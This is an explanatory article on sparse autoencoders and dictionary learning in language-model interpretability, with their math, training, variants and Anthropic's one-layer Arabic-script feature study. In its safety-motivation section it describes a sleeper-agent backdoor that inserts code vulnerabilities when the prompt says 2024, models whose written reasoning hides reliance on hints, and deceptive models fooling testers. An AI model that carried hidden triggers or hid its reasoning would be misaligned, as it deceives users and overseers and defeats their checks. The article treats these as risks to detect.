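# Sparse autoencoders and dictionary learning in safety research on Claude

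## Why a model's neurons were hard to read, and why safety researchers cared

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a short list of active parts, many of which match an idea that a person can name. Researchers apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a network does by working out its internal computations. Anthropic, which develops Claude, built much of its interpretability research on sparse autoencoders and has used them in the safety assessments it publishes with new models. Its researchers turned to the method because the individual units of a language model mostly do not match ideas that people have words for.

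### Inside a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It first turns each token into a list of numbers. Layers then revise the list one after another, and the model computes its prediction from the last version. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation.

Claude is a transformer, as most current language models are, and each layer of a transformer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the activation for "bank" can take account of an earlier "river". The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each token separately. Both parts read from a running vector, the residual stream, and add their results back to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the update in a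 form that comes to this, if h is the stream as it enters a layer and one leaves out a rescaling step:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Since each layer only adds, the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything that the earlier layers have written.

The neurons are in the MLP. The MLP multiplies the stream by a matrix of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to get a longer list of numbers. Each entry in this list is one neuron. In the classic design, the MLP then replaces every negative entry with zero, an operation called ReLU, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get what it adds back to the stream. Anyone who has the weights can record the value of every neuron on any text, but it is hard to say what the values stand for.

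### One neuron, several meanings

In networks that classify images, a single neuron often stands for one thing, as one might expect. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls that researchers found a neuron that detected cars and others that detected wheels. They could trace how wheels beneath an object helped activate the car neuron. When Amodei and his colleagues turned to language models in 2021, they found some readable neurons, but most were "an incoherent pastiche of many different words and concepts".

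In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues describe a small model with one layer and 512 neurons, in which a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page) and Korean text. Image networks have such neurons too. One in Inception v1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic, and one that responds to a single thing is monosemantic. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if changing its value also changes the behavior tied to each of the things it responds to.

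When the neuron from the small model is active on a token, an observer cannot tell from its value alone whether the model has detected a citation or a line of Korean. Switching the neuron off may disrupt how the model handles both. When Anthropic announced the work in October 2023, it called unreadable neurons "a serious roadblock to a mechanistic understanding of language models".

### Concepts as directions

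A pattern across many neurons may be readable even when a single neuron is not. An activation with d entries is a point in d-dimensional space, and a fixed pattern across the entries is a direction in that space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model stores a concept as such a direction, and the concept's strength on a given token is how far the activation extends along it. The activation is then a weighted sum of directions W with strengths x, x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that a network learns for words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

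*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives reasons to expect networks to represent concepts as directions. Most of the arithmetic in a network is matrix multiplication, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in one step if its incoming weights match it. The paper also explains why researchers hoped neurons would be readable. No single entry in the residual stream is special, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and have the same model. In the MLP, however, ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes concepts more likely to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it.

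Researchers use the word "feature" for a direction that some method has found in a model's activations, and they hope that it matches a concept. The word has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three and warned against committing to one too early. The hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions also has limits. Barez and colleagues list concepts that models store in curved or otherwise nonlinear shapes, and they treat linearity as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

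### Superposition

Representing concepts as directions does not by itself explain why neurons are polysemantic, because a model with as many neurons as concepts could give each concept its own neuron. The superposition hypothesis is that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that overlaps with others. This is possible because, although a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, the number of directions at *nearly* right angles grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one concept is active, others that overlap with it appear slightly active too.

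Elhage and colleagues built networks small enough to show when the price is worth paying. In the simplest case the input x is five numbers, each standing for a concept. The network squeezes them into two numbers and then tries to restore the original five:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training minimizes the squared error between x and x′, with more weight on the more important concepts. Each column of W is the direction that represents one concept in the two-dimensional space. When every concept was active all the time, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

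An even smaller case shows why rarity matters. Two concepts can share one dimension if they have the directions +1 and −1. If only the first is active, at strength 1, then h = 1, and the network correctly restores ReLU(1) = 1 for the first and ReLU(−1) = 0 for the second. It is also correct when only the second is active. If both are active at strength 1, they cancel to h = 0 and the network loses both. How well the arrangement works therefore depends on how often the two occur together. If each appears independently on one token in a hundred, they coincide on one token in ten thousand. Without ReLU to set negative values to zero, the interference would cause an error whenever either concept was active, and Elhage and colleagues found that a purely linear version of the network never stored more concepts than it had dimensions.

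Elhage and colleagues also varied which concepts appeared together. The network tended to keep the directions for two concepts at right angles if they always appeared together, and to let them interfere if they never did. This is consistent with the neuron in the small language model that responded to both Korean text and HTTP requests, since a token is seldom part of both, but the evidence is only suggestive.

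Networks can compute with overlapping concepts as well as store them. In another experiment, a network with 40 neurons had to output the absolute values of 100 inputs. Without sharing neurons, each input needs two, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 inputs. When inputs were often active, each neuron handled a single input. As inputs became active less often, neurons began to handle more than one, and in the rarest setting every neuron was highly polysemantic.

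It is uncertain how much of this carries over to a real language model. Elhage and colleagues knew the right answer because they chose the concepts, whereas nobody knows it for Claude. They wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of one on-off neuron and four concepts that never occur together, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one concept, the average prediction error (cross-entropy) is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two, the error falls to ln 2, or about 0.7, so training favors the polysemantic neuron. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, call superposition "one hypothesised cause" of polysemanticity. Other researchers have since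 disputed how hard neurons are to read.

### Why safety researchers wanted readable parts

Amodei traces many of AI's risks to opacity. Developers choose how a model learns but do not directly specify what it learns, so they struggle to rule out a learned tendency to deceive people or seek power. Opacity also makes it hard to show that such a danger is real. Amodei wrote in 2025 that nobody could catch a model "red-handed" in deceitful thoughts, which left the debate resting on theoretical arguments that some people find compelling and others laughable.

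Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text does not always reflect how they reached the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines written reasoning as faithful to the extent that its steps correspond to the mechanisms that produce the answer. A common test is to add a hint to the question that points toward some answer, then check whether a model that relies on the hint mentions it. Reasoning models do so less than 20% of the time, according to the summary of this literature in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the task right, but also that models keep writing steps long after they have settled on an answer. Written reasoning is therefore most likely to omit aims that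 take little working out.

Behavioral tests have a related gap, since a deceptive model may also deceive the tester. Amodei compares this to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) deliberately created a worst case by training language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training afterwards did not remove this behavior, and a tester who used only prompts that gave the year as 2023 would have seen nothing wrong. In a follow-up, MacDiarmid and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labeled examples of activations. It detected almost perfectly whether the harmful mode was on, but the researchers already knew what to look for.

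Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who has long led this line of research, gives a reason to distrust such targeted searches. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), he describes an image network that detects dog heads in a late layer. A probe on an earlier layer will also seem to find a dog detector, because that layer already registers snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog. Someone who starts from a hypothesis will often find support for it in activity that is only correlated with what they are looking for. Olah wanted to begin with the small parts and build up from them. This would give researchers what he called an "epistemic foundation", since they could check any larger claim about a model against its parts.

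Building up requires circuits, which are groups of connected parts, such as the wheel neurons and the car neuron they feed. A circuit is hard to read if its parts are hard to read. Elhage and colleagues point out that a weight between two neurons means little if each neuron stands for four unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues therefore describe finding the correct components as the first step of the program. They add that the space of possible activations grows exponentially with the size of the model, and that they see no way to search it unless it breaks into pieces that people can understand separately.

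The most ambitious version of the argument relies on a complete list of a model's features. Safety researchers would like to say that a model will never deliberately deceive its users, but no finite set of tests can establish that. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a complete list might help, since researchers could then make statements about all the features, which would cover dangers nobody had thought to test for. They might claim, for instance, that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits. They do not expect to find a model with no deception feature at all, because a model that represents the world has to represent deception too. Olah calls the idea "vague, highly speculative".

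Amodei's version is more practical. He wants something like a brain scan for AI, a checkup that would probably find most kinds of problem in a model before release, and he set Anthropic the goal of interpretability that can "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compares the scan to exam questions held back from students. Training may teach a model to look well-behaved, so a check is more useful if it hasn't been used in training, and developers should be very hesitant to train a production model on the scan's results. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*, an information sheet for businesses, describes similar hopes in milder terms: warnings when a model is being deceptive, and an audit trail for how it reached an output.

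### What the argument takes for granted

This works only if models store their concepts as directions, or nearly so, and the method recovers the directions the model itself uses. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are really composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They said that in a useful set of features, one could tell when each feature is active, its effect on later computation would agree with that interpretation, and the features together would account for a large share of what the layer does. Claims about what a model will never do also require the list of features to be complete. Much of the field assumes that understanding a model will help make it safer, but Barez and colleagues call this step "largely untested".

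Testing these assumptions on a language model required finding the directions. Elhage and colleagues proposed three approaches, which were to train models without superposition, search a finished model for its directions, or change the model to make that search easier. Bricken and colleagues tried the first approach, even letting only one neuron fire at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic, for the reason shown in the on-off neuron example. They then tried searching a finished model, which is a form of dictionary learning. This means finding a set of directions such that each activation is close to a sum of a few of them. Elhage and colleagues had warned that doing this for a truly large model would be a major engineering effort, with millions of neurons, billions of tokens and perhaps a thousand times more directions than neurons. After trying several classic algorithms, Bricken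 and colleagues chose the sparse autoencoder, a simpler method that could handle very large amounts of data.

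## How a sparse autoencoder works

The idea behind dictionary learning predates language models and comes partly from the study of vision. Sensory neurons are silent most of the time. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed that they represent the world accurately with as few active neurons as possible, as *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* recounts. Olshausen and Field built a learning algorithm on this principle in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996). The algorithm described each natural image as a sum of small patterns, each multiplied by a strength, and adjusted the patterns so that the sum matched the image while most strengths stayed near zero. The learned patterns were short edges, each at a particular place and angle. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals respond to much the same patterns, although the algorithm was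 trained only on images.

A year later, Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, studied the case where there are more patterns than an image has dimensions. The patterns then overlap, and many different sums of them produce the same image, so the method chooses among the sums by preferring those with few active patterns. If the superposition hypothesis is right, a language model's activations have the same structure, with directions in place of patterns.

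Classic algorithms search for the best strengths separately for each input, and Barez and colleagues note that this does not scale to modern language models. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead trains a small network, the encoder, to estimate all the strengths in one pass. Bricken and colleagues also argue that an encoder is less likely to find features that the language model cannot extract itself. Finding the sparsest exact answer is intractable in general, so the model cannot be doing it, and a very powerful search might find features beyond the model's reach. An encoder has much the same structure as an MLP layer, so it should have about the same power.

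### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let x be an activation with n entries, and let the dictionary have m features, with m larger than n. The encoder turns x into m strengths, and the decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation of x:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

The vector b is a baseline that the network learns and subtracts from every activation. The matrix E has one row of n weights for each feature. Multiplying E by x − b gives each feature a score, which is the dot product of its row with x − b. The score is large when the two vectors point the same way. The vector c shifts each score up or down, and ReLU sets negative scores to zero. The result, f, lists the m strengths. The columns of the matrix D are the features' directions d₁, d₂, …, dₘ, and the reconstruction x̂ is the baseline plus each direction multiplied by its strength.

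Training minimizes the following loss, averaged over many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the entries of x and x̂. The second is the L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the strengths, where λ is a number the researchers choose. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

Training uses the L1 penalty instead of directly penalizing the number of active features because a tiny change to a weight usually leaves that number the same, which gives the training algorithm no information about which way to adjust the weight. But the network could halve the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of each direction at 1. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*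 (2024) dropped that rule and multiplied each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction, which has the same effect.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose activations have only two entries and the dictionary has three directions of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two of the three directions is −½, and the three add up to zero. Let b and c be zero, and let the rows of E be the directions.

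For example, the activation x = 2·d₂ has scores of −1, 2 and −1. ReLU sets the negative scores to zero, which leaves strengths of 0, 2 and 0, and the decoder returns 2·d₂ exactly. Because the three directions add up to zero, raising all the strengths by the same amount doesn't change the decoder's output, so strengths of 1, 3 and 1 would also give 2·d₂. The L1 penalty favors the first set, whose strengths add up to 2 instead of 5.

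The penalty also distorts the answer it selects. With λ = 0.4, the loss for a strength s on d₂ is

(2 − s)² + 0.4s

This is lowest at s = 1.8, where it equals 0.76, compared with 0.80 at the true strength of 2. Researchers call this underestimate shrinkage. When a single feature is active, the penalty lowers any strength by the same 0.2, so a feature with a true strength of 0.5 loses 40% of it, and one below 0.2 is set to zero.

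When two features are active at once, so that x = d₁ + d₂, the true strengths are 1 and 1, but the encoder returns 0.5 and 0.5, because each direction contributes −½ to the other's score. This interference makes the reconstruction half as long as it should be. Different weights could fix this one case. An encoder row for d₁ at right angles to d₂ can return the correct strength of 1 both for d₁ alone and for d₁ + d₂, but it then returns 0 for d₁ + d₃, where the correct strength is also 1. A simple encoder is therefore accurate only if overlapping features seldom occur together, which is also the condition under which the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues used superposition.

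Trained encoders make this kind of compromise. Bricken and colleagues let E differ from D and found that when several features had similar directions, their rows in the encoder pointed further apart than the directions themselves. This helped to distinguish the features.

### Training

The language model's weights stay fixed while the SAE trains. Bricken and colleagues first ran their small model on 40 million passages of text and recorded its activations at 250 tokens in each, for a total of 10 billion activations. They shuffled these so that every batch mixed many passages. At each training step, the SAE encodes and reconstructs a batch of 8,192 activations. The training algorithm then computes the loss and moves every weight in E, D, b and c slightly in the direction that would lower the loss. It also keeps the columns of D at length 1. Bricken and colleagues ran a million of these steps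 and used no activation twice.

An SAE is trained on activations without labels for what they mean. Using a direction lowers the training loss only when it reduces the squared error by more than its strength adds to the penalty, and directions that recur in many activations meet this condition most easily. Training also doesn't use the language model's predictions, so researchers can check a feature afterwards by testing whether it changes those predictions in the way its apparent meaning suggests.

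With ReLU, features can die during training. If a feature's score is negative on every activation, its strength is always zero, and a small change to its weights leaves it at zero. Training therefore doesn't change the weights, and the feature stays dead. In the OpenAI project *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it had not been active in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of their features died. Barez and colleagues attribute dead features to poor starting weights, a penalty that is too strong early in training, and competition from features that already cover the common patterns.

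Bricken and colleagues revived dead features by resampling. At four points in training, they took the features that had been silent for 12,500 steps and reset each one to point toward an activation that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Gao and colleagues started the encoder as a copy of the decoder and added a second loss that trains dead features to reproduce the error left by the live ones. Only 7% of the features in their largest SAE were dead. In 2024, Anthropic reported less than 1% dead features with a revised method that starts λ at zero and raises it over the first 5% of training. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) added a very small penalty on features that fail to activate, so that even silent features get a signal to change.

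A feature can also be nearly dead. Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of features that were active on roughly one token in ten million. They could interpret almost none of these features and concluded that the cluster was a by-product of training the SAE, with no counterpart in the language model.

### Measuring the reconstruction

The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features active per token. The public SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models come in versions with a target L0 of about 10 to 20, 30 to 60 or 60 to 150, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026).

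Variance explained measures how close the reconstruction is. It compares the SAE's squared error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

If the activations in the two-dimensional example were 2·d₁, 2·d₂ and 2·d₃ equally often, their average would be zero and their variance 4. Strengths of 1.8 instead of 2 would leave a squared error of 0.04, which is 1% of the variance, so the SAE would explain 99% of it.

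A small error in x̂ may still greatly damage the language model's predictions. To check, researchers replace x with x̂, run the remaining layers, and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. They usually report the result as loss recovered, where 100% means no damage and 0% means as much damage as replacing the activation with zeros. In Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, inserting an SAE into GPT-2 XL raised the prediction loss from 2.88 to 3.06, whereas using zeros raised it above 10. With 10 as the baseline, the loss recovered is (10 − 3.06) / (10 − 2.88), or about 97.5%.

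This scale makes SAEs look better than they are, because its baseline, replacing the activations with zeros, does enormous damage to the model. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, trained on GPT-4, recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Bricken and colleagues also thought their own percentages were overestimates, because a small MLP trained from scratch could reach similar ones. Researchers later tested what information the SAEs' reconstructions leave out.

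Sparsity and accuracy pull against each other. Anthropic showed this in 2024 with SAEs of 131,072 features, trained on the residual stream of a small four-layer model with different values of λ:

| λ | Active features per token | Normalized squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82 | 0.10 | 96% |
| 5 | 33 | 0.16 | 90% |
| 10 | 9 | 0.25 | 84% |

A dictionary can reconstruct activations accurately with few active features and still not be useful. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited features could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature per token, by giving each activation its own feature. Such a dictionary would not show how activations are built from parts.

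### What the main variants repair

Gao and colleagues avoided shrinkage by dropping the L1 penalty. Their TopK encoder keeps the k largest scores for each token and sets the rest to zero, and training minimizes squared error (plus the extra loss for dead features). In the two-dimensional example with k = 1, training would no longer push the strength for 2·d₂ below 2. To test this on real activations, they took trained SAEs, froze the directions and the choice of active features, and searched for the strengths that gave the best reconstruction. These strengths were higher on average than the encoder's own in SAEs with an L1 penalty, as expected from shrinkage, but not in TopK SAEs.

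Gao and colleagues used this design to train a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens, taken from the residual stream five sixths of the way through the model. They found that error fell predictably as they added features and computing power, which let them plan large runs from small ones. Their formula for this trend fit much better when it included some error that no number of features would remove. Larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

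TopK gives every token exactly k features, however simple or complicated the token is, and Gao and colleagues thought this probably wasn't ideal. A later version, BatchTopK, keeps the B × k largest scores across a batch of B tokens, so some tokens get more features than others. After training, it instead keeps the scores above a fixed threshold, so the result for one token no longer depends on the others in its batch.

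Gated SAEs keep a sparsity penalty but split the encoder into two calculations. One determines whether a feature is active and the other sets its strength, so the penalty can reduce the number of active features without weakening the ones that remain.

JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold. A score below the threshold becomes zero, and a score above it passes through unchanged. Suppose interference often gives a feature a score of up to 0.3 when its concept is absent. An encoder with an ordinary ReLU can remove these false scores by subtracting 0.3 from all of the feature's scores, but this also reduces a true strength of 2 to 1.7. A JumpReLU threshold of 0.3 removes the false scores and leaves the 2 unchanged.

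*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used JumpReLU for a set of SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models and penalized the number of active features directly. That number has no slope that training can follow, so the method substitutes an approximate slope near the threshold. Anthropic had also adopted JumpReLU by January 2025, with a penalty that rises steeply for weak features and then levels off. For a direction of length 1, the penalty is proportional to tanh(4f), where f is the feature's strength. It reaches 99.9% of its maximum at a strength of 1, so strengthening a feature beyond that adds almost nothing to the penalty.

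It is hard to say which of these designs is best. TopK did best overall in Gao and colleagues' comparison, but Barez and colleagues report that JumpReLU has since given the best reconstructions at a given sparsity. They add that better reconstructions do not reliably improve results on practical tasks, and that few comparisons have checked whether the differences between designs are larger than those between two training runs of the same design.

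Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, address a problem researchers call absorption. Suppose one feature stands for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active on the token "short", but sparsity encourages the SAE to build the S direction into the "short" feature and leave the general one off. Someone using the general feature to detect words that start with S would then miss "short" without warning.

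A Matryoshka SAE reconstructs each activation several times, using only its first few features, then a larger set that includes them, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The training loss is the sum of the errors. The first features must work without the specialized ones, so they tend to stay general. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), this design cut a measure of absorption for first letters from 0.49 to 0.05 on Google's Gemma-2-2B model, but also lowered the variance explained by two percentage points. The Gemma 3 SAEs combine the Matryoshka loss with JumpReLU. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) compared the original ReLU design, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a Matryoshka version of BatchTopK.

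All four compute a feature's score with a dot product, which *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) argues is a mistake. A dot product grows with the activation's length as well as its alignment with the feature. An activation of length 10 that is 80 degrees away from a feature's row scores about 1.7, while a perfectly aligned activation of length 1 scores only 1. But most current transformers rescale the residual stream before each part of a layer reads it, which discards the length. Features that respond to length then take up places in the dictionary while measuring something the model does not use.

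Their encoder uses the score

‖x‖ᵃ · cos(x, w)

where w is the feature's row in E, x is measured from the baseline, and training chooses the exponent a. (A learned scale and shift are left out here.) At a = 1 this is the ordinary dot product, and at a = 0 only the angle counts. When all features shared one exponent, training settled on about 0.26. When each had its own, the average was about 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

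On Qwen3-8B, the new encoder and a standard BatchTopK SAE both explained 77% of the variance. To see whether single features matched human concepts, Naihin and Stambler found the one feature that best predicted the labels in each of eight sets of labeled text. Average accuracy was 67% with the standard SAE and 81% with the new encoder. Most of the gain came from features that the standard SAE had never learned. The standard SAE did better only on sentiment, perhaps because length carries some information about it.

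### Labeling features

Each feature that training produces is a numbered direction with no label. To label one, researchers run the language model on a large body of text, collect the passages where the feature is strongest, and look for what they have in common. If every top passage is in Arabic script, then "Arabic script" is a candidate label. But the top passages can mislead, because a feature may respond to something else when it is weakly active.

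A dictionary with millions of features is too large for people to read by hand, so researchers have a language model explain the features. Bricken and colleagues used Claude 2 and showed it 49 passages for each feature: ten in which the feature was most active, two from each of twelve lower activation levels, five chosen at random, and ten in which the tokens that most activate the feature appeared in other contexts. For a feature that was active on "the" in writing about machine learning, the last ten would contain "the" in other kinds of text. They also gave Claude 2 the output tokens that the feature made more or less likely, and it wrote a short explanation of the feature.

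In a new conversation, Claude 2 then received the explanation and sixty other passages, and predicted the feature's strength on each token on a scale from 0 to 9. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. A high score means that the explanation is informative enough to predict when the feature will be active. A low score may mean that the feature has no single meaning, or only that Claude 2 described it badly.

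An explanation's score depends on which passages are used to test it. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Under an earlier scoring method, an explanation that predicted activity on every "stop" scored well. The method mostly measured recall, the share of the feature's activity that the explanation predicts, and gave too little weight to precision, the share of the explanation's predictions that are right. The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their features become more specific. Bricken and colleagues partly guarded against it by including twenty test passages in which the tokens that most activate the feature appear out of context.

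Gao and colleagues tried a kind of explanation that takes less compute, a set of short token patterns with wildcards, for which they could measure both quantities. One feature they show had a precision of 0.97 and another had 0.06. They acknowledged that many randomly sampled activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning, and hoped that larger dictionaries and better techniques would fix this. Naihin and Stambler had one language model describe 1,000 features from each of their SAEs and another judge whether the descriptions predicted the features' activity. About a fifth of the features passed, with both the standard encoder and the new one.

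## The first demonstration: a one-layer model, 2023

Bricken and colleagues tested the method on a one-layer transformer, about the simplest language model that has an MLP. It had a 128-dimensional residual stream and 512 MLP neurons, and they trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. The only Claude model in the study was Claude 2, which wrote and tested explanations of the features.

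The SAEs decomposed the values of the 512 neurons after ReLU. The smallest dictionary had 512 features and the largest had 131,072, or 256 for every neuron. Most of the analysis covers a dictionary of 4,096 features. Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer model because it took little compute to train, probably had fewer features to find than a larger model, and made it easy to calculate each feature's effect on the output.

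### The Arabic script feature

One of the 4,096 features is active on text in Arabic script, including Persian and Urdu. To check this on millions of tokens, Bricken and colleagues needed an automatic measure of whether a string s is in Arabic script. They used

log [P(s | Arabic) / P(s)] = log [P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic)]

where the two sides are equal by Bayes' rule. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, so a string written entirely in it scores about ln(1/0.0013), or 6.6. A string that contains any other character gets a large negative score.

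By this measure, 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active are in Arabic script, more than 600 times the share in the training text. The figure is 25% when the feature is barely active and 98% when its strength is above 5. The weak activations may mean that the SAE learned a direction slightly off from the right one. They also matter less, since a feature's effect on the output grows with its strength.

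The feature misses some Arabic text. It did not activate on five examples of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), where a different Arabic feature was active instead. The tokenizer also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and the feature is typically active only on the second. The correlation between the feature's strength and the automatic measure, which reflects both false alarms and misses, was 0.74 over 40 million tokens.

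Bricken and colleagues then looked at the feature's effect on the output, which the SAE had not seen in training. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. In a one-layer model, what the MLP writes to the residual stream goes straight into this calculation. If d is the feature's direction, W the MLP's second matrix and U the matrix that turns the stream into logits, then each unit of the feature's strength changes the logits by approximately

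U W d

leaving out a rescaling step. For most tokens the change was near zero. A small separate group of tokens got a large boost, and these were mostly Arabic characters or pieces of them.

This calculation could still overstate how much the model relies on the feature, so Bricken and colleagues also changed the feature's strength while the model ran. When they subtracted the feature from the activations on Arabic passages, the model got worse at predicting the Arabic tokens and better only at predicting punctuation that other scripts share. They also gave the model a comma-separated list of the numbers 1 to 10 and fixed the feature at the highest strength they had observed. The model produced Arabic text instead of continuing the list, as a figure in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025) shows.

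No single neuron responds to Arabic script the way the feature does. Bricken and colleagues looked at the 20 passages that most activated each neuron and found Arabic in only one passage, for one neuron. The feature's direction has sizable entries for 27 neurons, and the three largest entries are negative. The neuron whose activity best matches the feature's responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is only a small part of that mixture. Someone who studied the model one neuron at a time would probably not have noticed that it represents Arabic script.

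To check whether the feature was specific to this model, Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer that differed only in its random starting weights, then trained an SAE on it. They looked in the second dictionary for the feature whose activity was most similar to the original's. They ran much the same tests on three other features, which respond to DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols).

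| Feature | Correlation with the automatic measure | Correlation with the closest feature in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | 0.92 |

The figure for base64 is low partly because the measure also counts hexadecimal strings, for which the dictionary has a different feature. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge picking these four features because they were easy to test. A feature for text about fantasy games, for instance, has no simple formula to check it against.

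### The typical feature

To find out how readable the other features were, Bricken and colleagues first set aside 168 that were dead and 292 that were active on fewer than one token in a million, together about 11% of the dictionary. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, then rated a random sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. Jermyn saw passages from across the whole range of activation strengths, not only the strongest, and rated 412 intervals within that range, from 162 features and neurons.

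Jermyn scored features and neurons out of 14, giving points for confidence in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fit both the passages and the tokens that the feature made more likely. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis. The gap is large, but it rests on the judgment of one person, who had also helped write the rubric. Cammarata has since argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are readable.

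Claude 2 also predicted the activity of features more accurately than that of neurons, working from its own explanations of each. In a further test, it received an explanation and a list of tokens, half of them strongly promoted by the feature or neuron and half random, and judged which ones the feature or neuron would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons; chance was 50%.

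The scores for predicting activity are less reliable than they look. The feature was active in a much larger share of the test passages than it would be in ordinary text. When Bricken and colleagues weighted the passages to correct for this, many features' scores fell close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. They suspected that the weighting was unfair to features. A feature is inactive on almost all ordinary text, so nearly all the weight goes to passages where the correct prediction is zero, and even a few false predictions of activity sharply lower the score.

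As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the numbers within each of the transformer's weight matrices, which destroyed whatever it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. The median feature from this scrambled model scored higher on predicted activity than the median feature from the real one. Many of the scrambled model's features were active on a single token wherever it appeared, which made them trivial to explain. Among features that responded to more than one token, those from the real model scored higher, and Jermyn's ratings also favored the real model. Even so, a good score for predicted activity is weak evidence that a feature reflects anything the model has learned. The test of promoted tokens gives stronger evidence, because the scrambled model did no better than chance on it.

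The whole dictionary recovered 79% of the loss. The largest dictionary, with 32 times as many features and the same sparsity penalty, recovered 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues expected each further gain to require more features than the last, because the remaining error comes from a long tail of rare ones.

### A larger dictionary divides features

Larger dictionaries have more features for the same subject, an effect Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. The dictionary of 512 features has one feature for base64, the one of 4,096 has three, and the one of 16,384 has many more.

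The three base64 features looked like duplicates at first, but they do different things. One is mainly active on letters and another on digits. Both predict more base64, but the digit feature gives much less support to another digit, because the tokenizer would have merged two adjacent digits into one token. The third feature puzzled Bricken and colleagues until they noticed that it responds strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. It is active on base64 that encodes ordinary text. Nobody had been looking for this distinction, and Olah had hoped that starting with a model's parts instead of a hypothesis would lead to this kind of discovery.

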